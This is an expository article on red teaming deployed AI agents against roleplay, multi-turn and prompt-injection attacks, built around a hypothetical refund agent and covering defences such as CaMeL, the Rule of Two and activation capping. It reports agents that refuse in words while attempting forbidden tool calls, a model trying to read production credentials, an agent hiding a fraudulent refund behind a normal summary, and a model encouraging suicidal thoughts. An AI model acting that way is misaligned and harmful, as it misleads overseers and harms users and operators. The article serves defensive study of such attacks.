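# Continuous adversarial testing of deployed AI agents against roleplay and multi-turn jailbreaks

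## What it means to jailbreak an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model or an agent to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbroken chatbot produces text, but a jailbroken agent can also make a payment, change a grade or copy a stranger's medical record. Companies look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures. Continuous testing is red teaming that goes on throughout deployment. Testers attack the system, the failures they find are repaired, and they attack it again.

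### The agent loop and the system around it

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function that the output names) and puts the result into the next prompt. For example, a hypothetical online shop runs a customer-service agent (the "refund agent") with one tool that looks up accounts and another that issues refunds. The shop's written instructions allow a refund only to the customer who placed the order, only within 30 days of delivery, and only to the card used to pay. Refunds above $200 need an employee's approval.

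A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The software combines the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a line in a fixed format that names the look-up tool and the order number. The software runs the look-up and appends the record to the text. The model reads the longer text and outputs a second call, for a $45 refund to the original card. The payment system issues the refund, the software appends the confirmation, and the model writes a sentence to the customer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages, including planning and reflection, but notes that simple tool-calling agents skip those two.

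An agent's model produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions such as payments, so a company can place checks between the model's output and the action. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model as the same kind of text, which lets an attacker put instructions where the designer expected data.

A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, memory, filters and monitoring. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, observe that the model is only the core of an agent, yet most security research still focuses on it. The rest of the system determines how much harm a mistake does. Shahriar and colleagues sort systems by their authority to act, from level 0 (recommendations only) to level 3 (work from start to finish with little or no human intervention).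 A level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens. The refund agent is at level 2 because it acts alone except on refunds above $200.

### Who attacks, and where the text enters

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types the attack into the ordinary chat window. An identity check doesn't stop this because, as *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out, the user is authenticated and the problem is what they ask for.

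A roleplay jailbreak gives the model or the user a false role or setting in which the forbidden act seems allowed. For example, a user of the refund agent might pose as a shop employee. NIST classifies roleplay among attacks that set a model's abilities against its safety goals, in this case its readiness to adopt a persona. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attack over several messages, none of which has to look forbidden on its own. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a single-turn attack, by contrast, as one that succeeds in a single query without using the conversation's history. The two types of jailbreak, roleplay and multi-turn, can overlap because a user can build up a false role over several messages.

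In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent retrieves through a tool while working for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail. NIST notes that the user is often the victim. Testing an agent against one kind of attack therefore reveals little about how it handles the other. For example, a defence that treats tool results as untrusted does not protect against a customer who lies to the agent.

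Researchers disagree about what to call a jailbreak. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "jailbreaking" for requests that an agent should refuse in every context, such as help with a biological weapon. It uses "direct prompt injection" when a user gets an agent to break its operator's rules on an otherwise permissible task. A false refund would be direct prompt injection, since refunds are the agent's job. The developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks". The narrow usage is practical because a model maker can train a model to refuse weapons recipes everywhere but doesn't know one shop's 30-day refund limit, so an agent that reliably refuses the recipes may still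 grant false refunds. For the shop, though, the attacker and the channel are the same in both cases, and the broad sense of "jailbreak" covers both.

### Failure in words and failure in action

Suppose a user asks the refund agent to refund a stranger's order to a new card. The agent can fail in what it says, by revealing the stranger's address, or in what it does, by issuing the refund. Once it issues the refund, the shop has lost the money regardless of what the agent writes. If the agent then writes that it cannot help with other people's orders, anyone who reads only the chat transcript would count the exchange as a refusal.

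In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured the mixed case, in which a model refuses in text but still attempts the forbidden tool call. In February 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools in six regulated fields and ran seven scenarios in each: five jailbreaks, some of which used false personas, and two plain forbidden requests. They scored the final text and the tool calls separately. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7%. When the instructions told the models to check authorisation first, 219 mixed cases remained in roughly 4,500 runs. The mixed case is therefore uncommon overall, but for some models a written refusal is poor evidence that the model attempted nothing forbidden. The order of events makes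 no difference to the shop, which has lost the money either way, but it complicates the interpretation of these results, because some models may have made an exploratory call first and refused afterwards. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) documents models doing this, declining in words after they had already issued the retrieval call.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's refusal in chat predicts what it does once it has tools. The study gave matched requests to five open-weight models with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools and was prompted normally. Command R's figure is low largely because it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. Most of the models are small, and the rates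 may not hold for the largest models, but a chat-only safety test would have missed these unsafe calls in all five.

An agent's text output can also look normal after the agent has taken a harmful action. In one indirect prompt injection case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a telecom agent running GPT-5.2 was asked to summarise a forum thread. It refunded a non-refundable gift-card order and then returned a normal summary.

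The closest tested parallel to the refund agent is in *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a retail agent with 33 tools. The attacker is a simulated customer who sees the agent's replies but neither its tool calls nor the shop's policy. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside e-mail address without the required approval. A matched harmless task asks for the refund on a gift card already on the account. An attack episode counts as safe only if the agent calls no forbidden tool and the database ends in the state that the permitted actions would have produced. Because of the second condition, an agent that resists the attack but then refuses the customer's legitimate request also fails. That is sensible for a shop, but it means that the benchmark's failure rate combines successful attacks with refusals of legitimate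 requests.

### The layers of protection

A deployed agent usually has several safeguards, and each works from a different part of the record.

| Layer | What it does | What information reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests | Everything in the model's input, true or false |
| System instructions | State the operator's rules in the model's input | None; the model reads them beside the user's text |
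| Safety classifier | A separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful | Whatever the operator sends it: one message, or the whole conversation |
| Tool permissions | Software rules on which calls may run, and with which arguments | The call and its arguments, without the conversation |
| Human confirmation | A person approves an action before it runs | Whatever the approval screen shows |
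| Monitoring | Logs and reviews activity so that staff can respond | Potentially every conversation and call, often after the event |

System instructions have a large effect, but it varies by model. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a short reminder to verify authorisation raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only from 21% to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of this apparent safety is inactivity, and an agent that stays safe by not using its tools would be of little use to a shop. Without the reminder, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, and the six models each avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of the runs where they made any call. That last measure is strict, because in four of the six fields any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden.

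A classifier's value depends on what the operator sends it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that an agent's effective conversation includes tool outputs and retrieved passages, so a classifier that reads only the customer's latest message has only part of the conversation to work from. NIST adds that attackers can target classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

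Tool permissions still apply when a jailbreak has persuaded the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on a layer that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results, the models attempted such calls about as often as before, but leaks of personal data into replies fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that a roleplay jailbreak was manipulation and that it should not comply. It then tried to read four production credentials, on the grounds that the access controls would handle any problem. The permission layer blocked the reads, which would otherwise have gone through.

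If the payment software allowed refunds only to the original card, the refund agent could not fulfill the new-card request, however convincing the story. That rule would not help determine whether the lamp was really broken. An employee who approves refunds above $200 could find out, but the approval screen would need to show more than the agent's summary, which may well repeat the customer's false account.

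### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed within a stated number of tries. If testers try to obtain 20 forbidden refunds from the refund agent, ten times each, and succeed in 20 of the 200 attempts, the rate by attempts is 10%. If those successes fall on 15 different refunds, the rate by goals is 75%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates usually count goals, although the name suggests attempts, and that papers often don't make clear how they count.

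Their main example compares two jailbreak methods on the chat model Llama 2 13B, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each request and counted a success if any of them succeeded; the second got one. A request that works once in a hundred tries will almost certainly work at least once in 392, so the gap cannot show which method is better. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that repetition also raised success rates in tests of indirect prompt injection against agents. Average success over five goals rose from 57% to 80% when the testers made each attack 25 times.

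The choice of goals can distort the figure just as badly. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and an average across them doesn't show which ones succeeded. Some goals are not harmful at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests. Models complied with these 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. In the political activities category, they judged one request in ten a clear violation of the provider's policy, seven in ten borderline and two in ten plainly allowed.

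The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be *a* times the share of real successes the grader catches, plus (1 − *a*) times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, and they differ only because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

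Part of this is easier with agents, because a program can check tool calls and database entries instead of interpreting prose. These checks also make mistakes. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of legitimate control runs, and 14.2% of those with DeepSeek V3.2. For the refund agent, a usable result might be that testers obtained six of 40 listed refunds that the policy forbids, using at most ten conversations for each, according to the payment records.

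## Four views on how to protect a deployed agent

Suppose the shop's testers obtain six of the 40 forbidden refunds. The shop could delay the launch until they obtain fewer. It could launch anyway, keep testing, and fix each weakness as it turns up. It could leave the model as it is and change the payment software to limit how much a fooled agent can pay out. Or it could doubt that one team's results are a good guide to what customers will manage.

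Each of these responses has serious defenders, most of whom also accept some of the others. OpenAI has argued in detail for continuous testing, but it also tells users to restrict what its agent can access. The British official who argues for restrictions also wants operators to log what agents do. The disagreement is mostly about where to focus effort and what should determine whether an agent is released.

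### Test hard before release

Before launch, a company can withhold a system without taking anything away from its users. After launch, withdrawing it cuts them off. Every customer lost access when a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 in June 2026. Some harms are also permanent. The shop may recover a false refund through the bank, but fixing the agent can't take back a customer's address it has given to a stalker. With the most capable models, the fear is that a user gets help with a cyberattack or a weapon and can still use that help after the company fixes the weakness.

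Government institutes that examine models before release follow this reasoning, as do the laboratories' own safety frameworks, which make release depend partly on test results. According to Anthropic's statement on the withdrawal, republished by IT-Online, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private testing organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic objected to the directive but wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before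 deploying powerful models.

Anthropic's statement also contains the main reservation about this view. The company suspects that no provider can currently resist every jailbreak and expects that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. If that is right, a clean result before launch means only that nobody found the weakness in the time available. Supporters can accept this and still argue that launch is the last point at which a bad result affects only the company.

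### Test and repair throughout deployment

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) argues for continuously hardening a browser agent against indirect prompt injections. The agent reads web pages and e-mails and can click, type and send messages on the user's behalf. OpenAI compares these attacks to online scams, which it doubts anyone will ever fully eliminate, and aims to make them steadily harder and more expensive. It expects attackers to keep adapting but thinks it can stay ahead of them because it can see the model's private reasoning, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. In December 2025 it announced a retrained model and stronger safeguards, after its automated attacker had found a new class of attack.

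The system under attack also changes. If a shop gives its refund agent a tool for gift cards or moves it to a newer model, the shop is no longer running the system its testers examined.

Anthropic's June 2026 statement applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks by users. Anthropic could not rule out jailbreaks, so it tried to ensure that only narrow ones would be easy to produce and that a universal one would be very hard. It also monitored for successful attacks so that it could shut them down. To make this monitoring possible, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, a change that it says has damaged its goodwill with customers.

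On this view, a company may release a system it knows is imperfect, as long as it can find and repair failures quickly. That conclusion is convenient for companies with products to sell. OpenAI's post does not include attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the update helped.

Companies that sell adversarial testing benefit when more of it is done. An article on the professional-advice site Mondaq, written by a team that sells such testing, describes an attack on a consumer assistant. The testers used only the chat window open to any customer and gained full control of the computer environment the agent ran in. They removed its safety instructions, which were in ordinary text files that the agent could edit, and turned it into a tool for attacking other users. The article doesn't name the product, so outsiders can't check the account. The case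 is still relevant because the attacker was the user, a situation that most published evidence on continuous testing doesn't cover. The article also attributes the failure partly to missing software limits, so it doesn't present testing as a complete answer.

Some security researchers think continuous testing doesn't address the real problem. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*) that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

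### Assume the model will be fooled and limit what it can do

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning to this effect, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The warning compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. SQL injection is now rare because developers learned to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received so far.

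David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges than it has can get to act on their behalf. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software. Filters for known attack phrases are a poor substitute because an attacker can always reword them. Logs of failed tool calls are more useful because most attackers need several attempts, and defenders may detect them from the early failures.

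The NCSC advises that if the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model. The release decision then depends on the worst the agent could do, and a low attack success rate is not enough to justify giving it dangerous tools. The NCSC bases its warning on how models work and on the history of web security, and provides no measurements. Its main example is an indirect prompt injection, in which text is hidden in a job applicant's CV.

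#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds such limits into the agent itself. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. The design develops his own earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that proposal with a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named employee. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

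1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: find the notes, have them summarised, send the summary to the employee. It never sees the notes.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can distort the summary but cannot send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against the operator's policies. It can block a call or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

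Hidden instructions therefore cannot add steps to the program. They can still corrupt the data that passes through permitted steps, which is the problem the policies address. For example, a policy might forbid the program from emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well tool-using agents resist indirect prompt injection. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own defence completed 59. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task.

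*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Every attack failed with the checks on, but the agent became far less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. So the policies stopped those attacks, and dividing the agent between two models was not enough. Two further attacks succeeded on a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

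All three studies propose competing defences, so their authors had a reason to show CaMeL at a disadvantage, and *SecureClaw* ran it through an adapter. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL's design, describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The size of the loss probably depends a good deal on the model and the policies, but all of these groups found some loss.

The protection also weakens when agents work together, because a guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of database records into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database could therefore reach a planning model, and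 the system e-mailed job applicants' details to an outsider. On the group's own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with a version that kept trusted and untrusted parts separate when passing them between agents.

Agents that operate a computer screen are even harder to protect, because the planning model must decide what to click without seeing the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a program in advance with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still plant a fake cookie notice on a web page and steer the agent down a branch the program allowed, such as a click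 that led to a malicious site.

Supporters of this approach openly accept that it makes agents less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) reports on a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler design rule for the same problem. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

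- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work alone. It needs a person's approval, or some other reliable check, before it acts.

The reasoning is that an attacker must complete every step to steal data. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions, collects the contents of the inbox and sends them to the attacker. The designer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from the real inbox, or having the user approve each outgoing message. The choice depends on the job. A research assistant can browse the open web in a browser with no logins, for example, and an internal coding agent can work on live systems if it reads only material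 from known authors.

Meta doesn't claim that the rule is sufficient. A user may approve a request without reading it, and the rule doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes. Meta also expects that some valuable uses won't fit the rule, such as background work in which constant approvals would defeat the purpose. The post describes hypothetical designs and reports no test of whether agents that follow the rule suffer fewer successful attacks.

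#### What the limits do for the refund agent

These designs mostly assume an honest user, so they protect the shop differently when the customer is the attacker.

CaMeL's planning model treats the user's request as trusted. If a customer asks for a refund to a new card, the model may write a program that looks up the order and pays the new card, and the interpreter will run it as written. The shop loses the money even though the separation works as intended. CaMeL would help if a third party hid instructions in text the agent reads, such as a product review. Against the lying customer, the useful part is the rule that refunds go only to the original card, and the payment software could enforce that rule without a second model.

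The shop could treat the customer's message as untrusted and give it only to the quarantined model. The shop would then have to supply the program, which would read the claim, check the order, the date and the card, then pay or refer the case to an employee. This would make the agent similar to a web form. A customer could no longer invent a new kind of payment, but could still lie about the lamp.

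The refund agent has all three properties listed in the Rule of Two, because it reads customers' messages, opens account records and pays out money. It therefore needs supervision, and requiring approval only above $200 leaves smaller refunds unsupervised. The approval also has to come from the shop, because a dishonest customer would confirm a false refund. Meta's example of a travel assistant asks for human confirmation before it makes a booking, which works when the person confirming would suffer from a mistake.

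The NCSC's warning repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This idea fits jailbreaks best. An agent talking to a customer could open only that customer's orders, so no story would get it to reveal a stranger's address. Applied strictly, though, the rule might restrict the agent more than the shop would like. Customers have no right to issue their own refunds, so the agent could only file a request for someone else to decide.

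If the shop wants automatic refunds, it can cap them. A cap of $200 per refund limits each loss but not the total, since 100 false claims in a day could cost $20,000. A cap of $2,000 a day on all automatic refunds also limits the daily total, but once false claims use it up, honest customers must wait for an employee. The shop should set the cap based on how much fraud and delay it will accept.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. Its August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, tells security teams that, besides requiring a valid login, they should verify whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

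### Treat red-team results as weak evidence

An early statement of this view came from Feffer and colleagues, who examined six red-teaming exercises by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none ended in a decision not to release the model. This weakens the argument that testing before launch is valuable because it lets a company hold a system back. The sample may exaggerate the point, since the group worked from public reports and a company that shelved a model might never have published one.

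The exercises also differed so much that their results were hard to compare. Some expert teams worked for six or seven months, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to focus on areas where they could succeed easily. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none to a full account of the costs. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest in who does the testing, because a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release and an outside team usually has no power to block one. They concluded that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies or regulators offer it as the answer to every risk.

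The study predates most of today's agents, and its conclusion was milder than that phrase suggests. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the authors called such tests necessary but perhaps insufficient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expressed a similar view in 2025, calling red teaming an important tool but recommending improvements.

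Later work has made the complaint about measurement more specific. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often adopt a definition of success from an earlier dataset or grader without stating it. It also applied eight graders to identical outputs and found that the choice of grader changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. That experiment used only two models and two attacks, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a high success rate may mean little. They sent 160 plain requests to an older chat model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and got at least one compliant answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study with a somewhat different grader, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues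 still accept red teaming as an "existence proof", since a single confirmed failure shows that the system can fail.

How much should a clean result reassure anyone? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent grants a false refund in a fraction *p* of attacks or in only half that. If *n* independent tests all come back clean, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

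[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

With *p* at 1%, 520 clean tests give a factor of about 0.07. This is useful evidence, since it cuts the odds to roughly a fourteenth of what they were. With *p* at 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the shop has learned very little. To cut the odds tenfold, the shop would need 458 clean tests if *p* is 1%, about 4,600 if it is 0.1%, and about 460,000 for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

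Kaur also uses the result against the sceptics. Finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one, if the harm is common enough that testers would have expected several. Testing with skilled attackers also takes far fewer attempts than testing with a fixed list of requests. If a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, one failed attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A team that would break both equally often provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows them for a real team. The calculation for a fixed list also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a dishonest customer looks for the one approach that works and then repeats it.

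### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about why these attacks work. If the weakness is built into language models, as the NCSC argues, training against known attacks leaves others open, and most of the effort should go into limiting the agent's tools. If the weakness comes mainly from gaps in training, OpenAI's cycle of attack and repair should keep shrinking it. The NCSC's explanation may not fully apply to jailbreaks, because a model that perfectly separated the shop's instructions from the customer's words would still have to decide whether to believe the customer.

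The case for testing before release depends on whether early tests predict later failures. A laboratory needs its test results to reflect what users would do, especially when it relies on a good result to release a model rather than a bad one to withhold it. The case for continuous testing depends on whether a patch also stops attacks related to the one that prompted it. If it does, each new failure could be harder to find, but if it doesn't, the company stays permanently behind the attackers.

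Finally, people who agree on all of this can still disagree about which failures matter. The shop can probably tolerate one customer talking the refund agent out of $45, but it may have to switch the agent off if the same words work for anyone who copies them from a forum. Anthropic and the US government had a similar disagreement about whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable 5.

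## How false roles lead agents to break their rules

Companies train a language model in stages, first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that this training leaves two weaknesses, and researchers still use their account to explain why jailbreaks work. A newer explanation comes from measurements inside the model, which show it moving away from its usual character when it takes on a role. Both accounts deal mainly with roles that users give the model. Users can also claim roles for themselves, such as manager or authorised tester, and this is the harder problem for agents.

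### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues called one weakness competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions, continuing a text plausibly, and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that the model can't refuse without doing badly at the other two. Roleplay jailbreaks do this with detailed instructions for playing a character. Playing a character is normally harmless, so the model has learned to go along with it. Once an answer has begun in the character's voice, a sudden refusal is also an unlikely continuation.

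The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers far fewer situations than the rest of the training. For example, GPT-4 could read harmful requests in an encoded form that its safety training had probably never included, and it answered about a third of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to attack this way because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded text.

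One attack gave GPT-4 instructions that conflicted with refusing, and it succeeded on 25% of 32 harmful requests. To test whether the conflict explained this, the group reversed the instructions, and the attack succeeded on none of the requests.

The strongest roleplay attack succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful roleplay. (The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for every roleplay attack on Claude, but its results list one at 9%.) With that training, Claude refused even a harmless request when it came with one of these roles, but at least one of the study's 28 attacks still worked on it for each of the 32 harmful requests.

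These models are old, and the tests used a chat window without tools. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the companies' models or training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the causes insufficiently understood and treated the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis. Xu and colleagues attribute jailbreaks mainly to a model's failure to separate instructions from content, but this does little to explain why a false role works when a plain request fails.

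### The model's usual character

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, which is itself a character that it learned in training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. They worked with three models whose internals are open to outsiders: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure had four steps:

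1. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, with five versions of the instructions for each character.
2. Another model picked out the answers that stayed fully in character, and the group averaged the activations for each character.
3. They also averaged the activations for answers that the model gave as itself.
4. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's normal answers.

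They named the resulting direction in the activations the Assistant Axis. A high value along it means the model is close to its usual character. They also searched for the direction that best separated the characters, without labeling which answers were normal, and found a similar one. The similarity between the two directions was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Consultants and analysts were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

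Lu and colleagues then tried 1,100 persona jailbreaks, each giving the model a character likely to go along with a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked alone. When the group strengthened the assistant direction, harmful answers became much rarer. The models usually still answered, but steered the question towards something harmless.

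A model that has moved away from its usual character can give harmful answers, but it doesn't always do so. In another experiment, the group gave a model a role in one message and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the role had moved the model, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular role also mattered, as the angel and demon roles moved the model about equally far from the assistant, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

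Models also drifted from their usual character when nobody was attacking them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks but moved away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. How close a model was to its usual character depended mostly on the latest message, so a model that had drifted could also return. After Qwen had taken on the role of a dealer in inside information, several ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards its usual assistant character, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

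#### Limiting the movement

To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues set a floor under its position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* the assistant direction and *τ* the floor, the method replaces *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* points in the assistant direction. If the term is above *τ*, the minimum is zero and *h* stays the same. If it is below *τ*, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the term to *τ*. The group set *τ* at about the term's average value in the model's normal answers and applied the formula in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

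Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its own summary. At least 65% of the attempts had succeeded before, so even a 60% reduction would leave more than a quarter successful. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by their results on the same kinds of tests, so the effect on other attacks may be smaller. None of the four benchmarks measured how well a model uses tools, which a shop would most need to know.

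#### Replication and criticism

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated part of this work on Qwen in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. Using far fewer characters and questions, they found almost the same direction in English (similarity of 0.964 to the original). They then tested a widely shared roleplay jailbreak, also used by Wei and colleagues, in nine languages. Strengthening the assistant direction reduced the share of clearly useful harmful answers from 51% to 23%.

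In all 30 other languages that Yoo and colleagues examined, the model's normal state was already below the floor set for English, so capping would change the answers given to honest users. The direction also differed, with a similarity to the English direction of 0.911 in Spanish but only 0.378 in Swahili. A model did the translations and no human checked them, which could explain some of the difference. A shop with customers in several languages would still have to set and test a separate floor for each language.

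Other work questions whether a single straight direction can represent a character, and Lu and colleagues share this doubt. *PersonaManifold* (2026) argues that the differences between characters follow curves. In one of its examples, moving a model in a straight line from a gentle paediatrician towards a combative lawyer produced hedging and contradictory answers along the way. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the one true assistant direction.

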